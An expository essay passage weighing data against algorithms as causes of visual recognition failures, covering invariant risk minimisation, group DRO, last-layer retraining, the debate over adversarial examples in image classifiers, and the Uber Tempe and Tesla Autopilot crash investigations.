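Changing the augmentation alone made ResNet-50 rely mostly on shape, so an algorithm can change which cues a model uses. Whether a better algorithm can also prevent failures is a separate question. Researchers were already weighing better algorithms against more data before neural networks dominated the field.

### Before networks learned their own features

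In *The Role of Features, Algorithms and Data in Visual Recognition*, Parikh and Zitnick (2010) wanted to know why people were much better than computers at naming objects and scenes. People might have a better learning algorithm, more training data or better features. A feature is a measurement of a picture, such as how much of it is green. In 2010, engineers designed most features by hand, computed them for every picture and gave the numbers to a learning algorithm.

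Parikh and Zitnick compared how people and computers learn from the same lists of numbers. They showed people each list as a grid of coloured squares, to hide what the original picture showed. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw some labelled grids from each class and then sorted new ones. Even the best quarter of the workers did worse than the best of ten standard algorithms, and only about as well as nearest neighbour, which copies the label of the most similar training example. Their accuracy stopped rising after four to sixteen training examples, while the algorithms kept improving. The task was unnatural, though, and on one trial the workers' accuracy ranged from 34% to 50% depending on how the researchers displayed the numbers.

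Parikh and Zitnick then ran the ten algorithms on five datasets, with several kinds of features and between 2 and 100 training pictures per class. They compared the factors by analysis of variance, which gives each one a score:

F = variation in accuracy between the factor's settings / variation that the factors don't explain

Features had the highest score on every dataset except one of indoor scenes, where the computers did badly whatever the settings. Their lead was largest on photographs from the PASCAL contest, but people had supplied some of those features by noting whether each object was round or furry or had a head. Parikh and Zitnick warn that someone may call an object furry only after recognising it as a cat. The scores also depend on the range of settings, and comparing 2 pictures with 100 is a poor guide to the effect of a million.

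Parikh and Zitnick later described a finer version of the test in *Human-Debugging of Machines*. They replaced the components of a person-detection system with human workers in various combinations. On difficult pictures, accuracy rose most when workers labelled small patches as a head, an arm or a foot. Having them judge how the parts fitted together made no consistent difference.

Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2012), in *Do We Need More Training Data or Better Models for Object Detection?*, tested the effect of data more directly. They collected about ten times as many examples as PASCAL provided for 11 classes, and studied faces more closely with up to 900 examples. Their detectors slid templates across a picture, each a grid of weights that gives a high score where edges run in the expected directions. A detector could have several templates, such as one for frontal faces and one for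 profiles, and used whichever matched best.

At first, extra examples sometimes made the detectors worse. One cause was a setting that controls how closely a template fits its training examples. Engineers usually left it fixed, but the best value depended on the number of examples. Another cause was the loss function. A template trained only on frontal faces did better than one trained on faces from all angles, even on the full set of training images, where it made 470 errors and the all-angles template made 900. Yet the all-angles template had the lower loss, 1.29 compared with 3.48. This loss grows without limit as an example gets further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary, so a few unusual faces can distort the whole template.

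After Zhu and colleagues had dealt with these problems, accuracy still levelled off at about ten templates with 100 positive examples each. On faces, these templates reached an average precision of 76%. Detectors built from smaller, movable parts did better, scoring 91%. If each of P parts can be in any of L positions, the detector covers L^P arrangements, about 10^20 in their models, and can recognise arrangements that no training picture contains. A version limited to the arrangements in the training pictures scored 85%.

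Most of this improvement depended on extra data, because people had marked where the parts were in the training faces. A part-based detector that had to find the parts without these labels scored only 79%. In *Do We Need More Training Data?*, a longer journal version, Zhu and colleagues found that sharing parts without extra labels raised average precision from 76% to 78.5% on faces and from 56% to 64% on buses.

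The journal version also softened the claim that accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy was still rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each further equal gain would require several times as much data. Even for motorbikes, where accuracy rose fastest, reaching 95% would take about 10^12 examples.

Neural networks learn their features from the training pictures, so their features are a product of data and algorithm rather than a third factor. Parikh and Zitnick's finding that features matter most therefore doesn't favour either side. The ceiling that Zhu and colleagues found applied to simple templates on hand-designed features, and they noted that networks that learn features might respond differently to more data. But they expected the benefit of sharing parts to carry over to other designs. The filters of convolutional networks share parameters in a similar way.

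### Cues that hold in every environment

Those studies were about accuracy in general, but more recent methods aim at failures under distribution shift. One is invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in the same paper as their cows and camels example. It uses information about where each picture came from, which engineers usually discard. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. If engineers shuffle all the pictures together, they see only a strong link between cows and grass. If they keep the two collections apart as separate "environments", they can see that the link with grass varies, while the link with the shape of a cow does not.

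The method treats a network as a representation Φ, which turns a picture into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a label. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, the aim is to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), with w the best classifier for Φ in every environment

A representation that includes grass usually fails this condition, because the best weight for grass differs between the countries. Checking the condition exactly is too hard in practice, since it means finding the best classifier for each environment every time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

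minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ produces the final score and w is a single number that multiplies it. If multiplying every score by slightly more or less than 1 would lower the loss in some environment, the slope there isn't zero and the penalty is positive. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its training method on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The model had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were switched, so a model that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label for 80% of the pictures in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test set. Standard training gave 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% on the test. Invariant risk minimisation gave 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained on grey versions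 of the digits scored 73.0% on the test, so the method recovered most of the test accuracy lost because of colour.

The penalty does not always lead to the same model as the original condition. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, give an example with two yes-or-no cues. One agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. The other agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test. A model that meets the original condition uses only the reliable cue and has a squared-error loss of 0.18 in the test. Standard training leads to a loss of 0.28, and the simplified condition behind the penalty leads to 0.38. All three models give the same yes-or-no answers, so their losses differ only because their confidence differs. The calculation assumes unlimited data, and Kamath and colleagues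 prove that even infinitely many training environments may not fix the problem.

Invariant risk minimization can also fail when there are too few training environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed data that mixes stable features with features whose link to the label varies. When the mixture is linear, the method finds the right rule only if there are more environments than varying features. Photographs can vary in background, light, camera and much else, so a handful of environments would not be enough. For non-linear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some models nearly satisfy the penalised objective and look right on the training environments, yet behave like models from standard training when tested on sufficiently different data. The objective therefore doesn't rule out such models, though the proof doesn't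 show that training would select one.

Practical tests were discouraging too. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared methods for domain generalisation, the task of learning from several environments and making predictions in a new one. According to Kamath and colleagues, the comparison found that standard training with up-to-date networks and data augmentation did as well as the best of these methods. A new method can easily look better than it is if its inventors tune it more carefully than the baseline.

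### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, is meant for cases where engineers already suspect a particular spurious cue. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures, and only 56 of the 4,795 show a waterbird on land.

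Instead of the average loss, group DRO aims to

minimise max_g L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the network's parameters and L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. During training, each group has a weight, and the weights add up to one. When the network scores a picture, the algorithm raises the weight of that picture's group, by more if the loss is large, and rescales all the weights. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the picture, in proportion to the group's weight. Groups on which the network does badly therefore come to have more influence.

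On its own, the new objective was unreliable. A large network can fit every training picture, which brings the loss on all the groups close to zero and leaves no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which they wanted to recognise blond hair and in which only 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures show blond men. Worst-group accuracy there was 41.1% with either objective. The solution was a much stronger penalty on large parameters, which stops the network from fitting everything. These are the results on Waterbirds:

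| Objective | Penalty on large parameters | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Usual | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO | Usual | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Standard | Strong | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO | Strong | 96.6% | 84.6% |

The strong penalty helped group DRO and badly hurt standard training. A network that can't fit every picture must get some wrong, and the training objective determines which. Standard training produces errors on the rare group because they add little to the average loss. Testing the penalty only with standard training would have made it look harmful.

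Sagawa and colleagues then added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant they tuned. This gives more weight in training to small groups, which a network overfits most easily. After a wider search for good settings, worst-group accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 63.7% for standard training. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

A simpler change gave much of the gain. Keeping the standard loss but drawing pictures from the four groups equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. On CelebA, standard training reached 47.8% and group DRO 88.9%. Equal sampling isn't always a substitute for group DRO. On a language task, it did slightly worse than standard training, while group DRO gained 11 points.

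### Throwing pictures away

Idrissi and colleagues (2021) tested an even simpler remedy that changes only the data. They discarded pictures at random until all the groups were the same size, then used standard training. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, according to *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 pictures, so the four equal groups contain at most 224. On Waterbirds, the method worked almost as well as the specialised objective, even though it discarded 95% of the training set.

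So few pictures are enough partly because the networks in these experiments had already learned from ImageNet. Still, standard training does well on Waterbirds once the pictures are balanced, which counts against blaming the algorithm for the failure. The result also counts against blaming too little data, because the balanced set contains no new pictures.

### Had the network already learned the birds?

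A network that mistakes a duck on grass for a landbird might never have learned what ducks look like, or it might have learned this and given the grass more weight. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguished these explanations by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different proportions of matching backgrounds. They tested each network on ordinary pictures and on the same kinds of birds against plain grey. These are the worst-group accuracies:

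| Share of training pictures with a matching background | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any exceptions could recognise the birds in images with no background. Its features described the birds well enough, but its last layer, which combines the features into a label, gave too much weight to background features.

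This suggests a repair that needs little extra training. The engineer trains a network in the standard way, discards the last layer, freezes everything else, and fits a new last layer to a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. An extra penalty reduces the layer's reliance on features it doesn't need. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the fitting ten times on different balanced samples and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points on each. They got better results by fitting the new layer to pictures the network had not trained on than by reusing the training set.

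Training on ImageNet first may have made the bird test too easy, since ImageNet includes many kinds of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch on two-part pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit above another object. When the digit always predicted the class in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group of test pictures, in which the two halves disagreed. A new last layer could still name the class accurately from the lower object if that object was another digit or a piece of clothing. With cars and trucks, which are harder to tell apart, this worked well only if the digit didn't match the class in some training pictures, though 1% of them was enough. A network can therefore learn a cue without using it in its answers, but very simple shortcuts can keep it from learning a difficult cue well.

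Retraining the last layer also made an ordinary ImageNet network rely somewhat less on texture. Fitting the new layer to the painting-style version of ImageNet raised the network's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81% from training the whole network on that version. For texture, unlike the birds, much of the problem seems to lie in the features themselves.

### Group labels are also data

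These repairs look like changes to the algorithm, but most of them use information that standard training doesn't. Someone has to record the background of each bird or the sex of each person, at least for some of the pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues compared several methods by worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% |
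| Just Train Twice | Choosing settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Discarding pictures to balance groups | Training and choosing settings | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and choosing settings | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Retraining the last layer | Fitting the last layer and choosing settings | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Just Train Twice comes closest to a purely algorithmic fix. It uses a first network to find training pictures that probably belong to small groups, then gives these more weight when training a second network. But it still needs group labels on a separate set of pictures to choose good settings. Kirichenko and colleagues say virtually all methods in the field need such labels for this purpose.

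Choosing the settings can matter as much as choosing the method. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, standard training that stopped early had a worst-group accuracy of only 6.7% on Waterbirds, compared with the 74.9% in the table. An engineer needs group labels to see this difference and avoid the bad setting, because the average accuracies, 93.8% and 98.1%, both look fine.

The 28-point gain from group DRO on Waterbirds is therefore the combined effect of a new objective and new labels for the same pictures. Labelling backgrounds is usually cheaper than photographing ducks in fields. But group DRO works only for a cue that somebody has already noticed, although Sagawa and colleagues found signs that the method can tolerate imperfectly specified groups. It also can't help if no training picture shows a waterbird on land, because that group has no examples to give more weight to.

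### What the algorithm gains by itself

A stricter test of the algorithm adds neither group labels nor new photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues report suitable results for several versions of ResNet-50, which they tested on ImageNet and on the artworks of ImageNet-R:

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 76.0% | 23.8% |
| Originals and stylised copies | 74.6% | 27.6% |
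| Originals and stylised copies, then originals alone | 76.8% | 25.6% |

Adding stylised copies raised accuracy on the artworks by 3.8 points and lowered it on ordinary photographs by 1.4. Finishing the training on the originals raised accuracy on the artworks by only 1.8 points but also slightly improved it on photographs. These gains are small, and even the best version misclassified more than 70% of the artworks. The gains may also come partly from the data rather than the algorithm. The styles came from paintings, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, so the copies may have made the training data more like the test data.

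The augmentation that Hermann and colleagues used avoided this problem because it borrowed no styles. It raised accuracy on sketches by about 8 points but lowered it on ImageNet. These are among the more successful cases, since almost none of the robustness techniques in the survey of 204 models helped with natural shifts.

These figures all predate 2025 and come from a network that is small by current standards. The 2025 study of a training regime modelled on human visual development provides more recent evidence that the algorithm matters, but a network can rely more on shape without becoming much more accurate on shifted pictures. The version of ResNet-50 that did better on both photographs and artworks had a shape bias of 20.5%, slightly lower than the ordinary network's 21.4%.

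## Are adversarial examples a flaw of the data?

The failures so far involved something a person could see, such as an animal in a new place or a sofa with a leopard's spots. An adversarial example is an image that a model misclassifies after someone has changed it too slightly for a person to notice. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for resistance to such changes, lists a network with standard training that recognises 94.78% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. If an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, the network's accuracy falls to 0.00%. Accuracy under the worst changes the testers can find is called robust accuracy.

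Adversarial examples are hard to blame on the training data. A training set without cows on sand has an obvious gap, which more photographs can fill. But an adversarial picture of a cat is almost identical, pixel for pixel, to an ordinary cat photograph, and the training set has plenty of those. Researchers mostly treated the errors as aberrations and attributed them to the huge number of dimensions in a picture or to chance patterns in a finite training set.

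### Patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks make these errors because they have learned something true. In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

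average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if this still holds after the worst change δ that an attacker is allowed to make:

average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose that a faint pattern of pixels has an average value of 0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs, and that an invisible change to a photograph can move this value by 1. The pattern helps to sort ordinary photographs, but it is a non-robust feature, because an attack can lower its usefulness from 0.5 to −0.5, so that it indicates the wrong animal. If the shape of the ears is equally useful but an invisible change can move its value by only 0.1, it is a robust feature, because its usefulness stays at 0.4 or more under attack.

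Standard training selects features only for how well they predict the label, so it does not favor robust features such as ears over non-robust ones. Unlike the grass behind the cows, non-robust features still predict the label on new photographs and fail only when someone deliberately alters them.

### Training on filtered pictures

Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by trying to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They started with a network that had learned to resist small changes through adversarial training, which means training on altered pictures. For each photograph, they adjusted an unrelated picture until the network's internal features were nearly the same for both, then gave the adjusted picture the photograph's label. Any other pattern in it came from the original unrelated picture, so it should not have helped to predict the label.

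They then used standard training on the filtered pictures and tested the new network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. As a control, they repeated the process with a filter based on a standard network. In these results, the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

| Training pictures | Training method | No change | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
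|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Filtered by the robust network | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Filtered by a standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the pictures raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.49% to 48.20%. Standard training therefore doesn't make a network this fragile on every dataset. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the filter network, so the pictures probably didn't just encode the filter network's parameters.

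But changing only the algorithm raised accuracy further, to 82.48%. The filtered pictures also depended on that algorithm, because the researchers had to train a robust network to make them and couldn't have collected them with a camera. The experiment shows that the training images affect robustness, but not how to get robustness from better data alone.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

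In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful by themselves. They changed each training picture slightly, so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, and then made that class its label. For example, a picture that still looked like a cat to a person might be labelled "deer". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

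In one version they chose the new label at random, so the visible shape of an animal said almost nothing about its label. In the other they moved every class to the next one on the list, so that all cats became "deer". Here the visible shape predicted the training label, but a network that relied on it would also call the cats in the test "deer". These are the accuracies on ordinary test pictures, for CIFAR-10 and for a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes of animal:

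| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels moved by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the invisible changes must have contained real information about the classes. The last row is the stronger evidence because the network had to learn this information despite a visible cue that conflicted with it.

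This could also explain why a picture altered to fool one network often fools others. If separately trained networks learn the same non-robust features, a change to those features should fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered pictures with moved labels. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures.

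The experiment shows that some adversarial changes alter useful patterns, but not that all do. It also doesn't measure how much a network trained on ordinary photographs relies on such patterns.

### The replies in *Distill*

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond, and published six comments with replies in August 2019. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently replicated the altered-label experiment. The debate was therefore mainly about what the results meant.

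In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) examined whether the small changes also contained traces of robust features. If so, the new network might have learned from a faint version of something people can see. He found that these traces contributed a little to the result with random labels, but found no evidence that they affected the result with moved labels.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network could do well on the true test set without training on adversarially changed images. It could train instead on another model's mistakes, or on that model's answers to pictures from an unrelated dataset. The network might therefore just be copying what the other model had learned. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this restated their own hypothesis, since copying features that didn't work on ordinary photographs would not have produced a useful model.

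*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) posed the most serious challenge. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled the network they were designed for 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network of the same type only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the usual kind of adversarial example. He then repeated the experiment with moved labels. The new network scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs with the correct labels, but 75.9% with the moved labels, which counted "deer" as the right answer for a cat, for example. It had learned the visible shapes, but had learned almost nothing about the true classes from the invisible changes. These adversarial examples exploited quirks of one network, or "bugs".

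Nakkiran's repeat of the original experiment also suggests that networks don't always prefer non-robust features. With the usual adversarial examples and a limit on the change to each pixel, the new network followed the visible shape more often, giving the moved label 40.4% of the time and the correct label 23.7% of the time. With a limit on the total change instead, it gave the correct label slightly more often than the moved label, 33.2% compared with 27.3%.

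He also built a dataset that, he argued, had no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each picture was entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule could separate black from white even if an attacker changed every pixel by 0.9, on a scale from −1 to 1. But after a network had fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, a change of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test picture.

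Nakkiran argues that the network learned the right boundary early in training and then distorted it to fit the wrong labels. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, and so did removing the wrong labels. As in the cow example, changing either the data or the algorithm could fix the problem.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's results but said they had never meant that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the dataset is the only cause. Some architectures might be unable to learn the non-robust features at all. They claimed that fixing bugs won't be enough, because a network with no bugs could still rely on useful but fragile patterns. They also thought Nakkiran's first result supported their view, because the adversarial examples that a new network learned nothing from also failed to fool other networks.

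The experiments support this claim, though it is narrower than the title of their original paper suggests. A later paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), questions how separate the two kinds of feature are. It argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with patterns people recognise. Removing all the fragile patterns from a dataset might then remove some of the useful visible ones too.

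### Why robustness can take more pictures

Even an algorithm designed for robustness may not have enough data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple mathematical model. Each example x is a list of d numbers, its label y is +1 or −1, and

x = y · θ + noise

Here θ is a fixed list of d numbers of typical size 1, and the noise in each number has a typical size of up to about d^(1/4). Each number in an example is weak evidence of the label, but all d together are strong evidence. A learner can get a classifier with an error of at most 1% from one labelled example by multiplying the example by its label and using the resulting numbers as weights.

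Now suppose that an attacker can change every number by up to ε. Averaging n labelled examples in the same way still gives an error of at most 1% if

n ≥ c · ε² · √d

for a constant c and for values of ε between about d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no algorithm can do much better than guessing under attack, however much computation it uses.

A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. The weights learned from one example are mostly noise, of typical size d^(1/4). On an ordinary new example, this noise largely cancels out, while the signal adds up to about d. The worst change to the example makes the effects of the noisy weights add up instead, and can shift the score by about ε · d · d^(1/4). Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the signal is larger than the shift once n exceeds about ε²√d.

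If ε stays fixed, the number of examples needed therefore grows with the square root of the number of values in a picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, with a square root of about 55, while a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture has 150,528, with a square root of about 388. These figures only illustrate the growth, since photographs don't follow such a simple model.

The shortage of data doesn't affect every problem equally. In a second model, every value is −1 or +1, and rounding each altered value back to the nearer of the two removes any change smaller than 1. With rounding, one example is enough to train a robust classifier, although linear classifiers without it still need many more. Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar step greatly reduced the number of training pictures needed for robustness on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no significant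 difference on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified almost all of its training pictures under adversarial changes, but only 47% of the test pictures. This gap is estimation error, so training on more pictures should help.

Ilyas and colleagues consider this result compatible with theirs, because a network that ignores non-robust features gets less information from each picture and so needs more pictures. But the two explanations differ on what more data would do for standard training. In the simple model of Schmidt and colleagues, averaging enough examples gives a robust classifier without any special method. If non-robust features really predict the label, they will still predict it in a larger dataset, and standard training will keep using them.

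### How far robust accuracy has risen

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. Its aim is to

minimise the average of max_δ L(f(x + δ), y)

where f is the network, L is the loss and δ is any change within the limit. For each training picture, the algorithm looks for a small change that makes the loss as large as possible, then adjusts the network to lower the loss on the changed picture. Like augmentation, this counts as part of the algorithm.

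In an early copy of RobustBench, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.04% for a network from 2018 to 65.87% in late 2020. Extra data accounted for some of the progress. One group trained the same architecture with and without extra data for a related test, which limits the total change to a picture. The extra data raised robust accuracy from 74.50% to 80.53% and ordinary accuracy from 90.90% to 94.74%.

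Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached about 74% in the test that limits the change to each pixel, using 300 million pictures from an image generator. To estimate how far this approach could go, they trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

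where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. B and E also depend on how realistic the generated pictures are.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. Even with unlimited data, matching people would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the specialised chips available in 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that real progress needs better algorithms and architectures.

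In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the altered pictures. The researchers estimated that about a tenth of the pictures had been changed so much that their original labels no longer fitted. Part of the remaining error is therefore a fault in the test, which still marks answers against those labels.

RobustBench's best results had risen only slightly further by July 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The top CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.6%. On ImageNet, where the test allows changes half as large, the best model had a robust accuracy of 62.12% and an ordinary accuracy of 78.80%. The newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024, so these figures may understate the state of the art. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports further gains in robustness from changing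 how signals pass through a network, with a modest loss of ordinary accuracy.

Robust models are often less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared them with standard models of the same or a similar architecture and found that they were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. We would expect this drop if adversarial training stops networks from using useful patterns. The comparison doesn't prove that it does, because some of the CIFAR-10 architectures matched only approximately and the training recipes also differed.

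### Data, algorithm or neither?

Adversarial examples are poor evidence that bad training data is the main cause of recognition failures. The training pictures can be ordinary and correctly labelled, and the fragile patterns a network learns from them can be just as predictive in use as in training. The problem lies more in the standard training objective, which rewards average accuracy on unaltered pictures and doesn't require a network to ignore changes that people can't see. Adversarial training, a change to the algorithm, was the first method to raise robust accuracy well above zero.

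Both the theory and the gains from extra pictures show that the amount of data still limits how well the new objective works. But standard training on more photographs is unlikely to solve the problem. Adversarial training isn't a general fix for recognition failures either, since robustness to deliberate changes has rarely carried over to natural shifts.

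## What do failures of driving systems show?

A driving system does more than recognize objects. Recognition software labels the objects around the car, a tracker links each object's position to its earlier ones, a predictor estimates where the object will go, and a planner steers and brakes. In many systems, a person is also supposed to watch the road and take over when something goes wrong.

Crash investigators can often work out from a car's recordings which of these stages failed. But they rarely retrain the recognition software on different pictures, so they can seldom tell whether a wrong label came from the data or from the learning algorithm.

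### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, used the car's data to reconstruct what the software did:

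| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
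| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. It also had no provision for people who cross outside a crosswalk. It predicted by default that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, but it had no default path for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could use only such a person's movement to predict that they would cross, and only if it had consistently labelled them a pedestrian for long enough.

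The unstable labels did extra harm because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. The software couldn't calculate a speed from a single position, so after most changes it treated Herzberg as standing still. But keeping her earlier positions might not have been enough. When the label "vehicle" lasted long enough for the software to use earlier positions, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

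The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alarm and started to plan a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

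Only the wrong labels the system assigned could have come from a flaw in its training data. That data may have included few examples of people pushing bicycles, but the NTSB's explanation, that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system, fits a weakness in the algorithm equally well. The flaw might not have involved photographs, because every label in the table came from radar or lidar.

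Too little driving is unlikely to explain the failure. Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing between junctions. Uber probably had recordings of such people, but these could improve the system's classifications only if somebody selected and labelled them, then trained the system on them.

Better training data might still have saved Herzberg, since steady and correct labels would have let the software predict from her movement that she would cross. A different rule for tracking or braking might also have saved her. The car came standard with Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off to avoid interference between the radars. In Volvo's simulation, this system started to brake 1.4 seconds before the impact. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and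 cut the speed at impact to less than 10 mph in the other three.

The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also staged the scene on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle. A standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. These tests are good evidence that a car could have reacted in time. But they replaced both Uber's recognition software and its braking rules, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

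Uber mostly changed the system's rules. It made the software allow for people crossing outside crosswalks, kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, phased out the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften a collision and left Volvo's braking system switched on. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate, and the company changed too many things at once to tell how much each one helped.

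The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or lessen the impact. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars about five months earlier, and its supervisors rarely reviewed the videos of the remaining one.

### Crossing lorries and parked fire engines

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a lorry's trailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla said that neither the driver nor Autopilot had detected the white trailer against a bright sky. Mobileye said the vision technology it supplied was designed to prevent collisions with the rear of other vehicles and could not yet handle crossing traffic.

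Mobileye had not designed the system to recognise a trailer from the side. One could still call the failure a gap in the training data, since a system that has learned what vehicles look like from behind may not recognise one from the side. But adding pictures of trailers would have helped only if engineers had also made the car brake for them.

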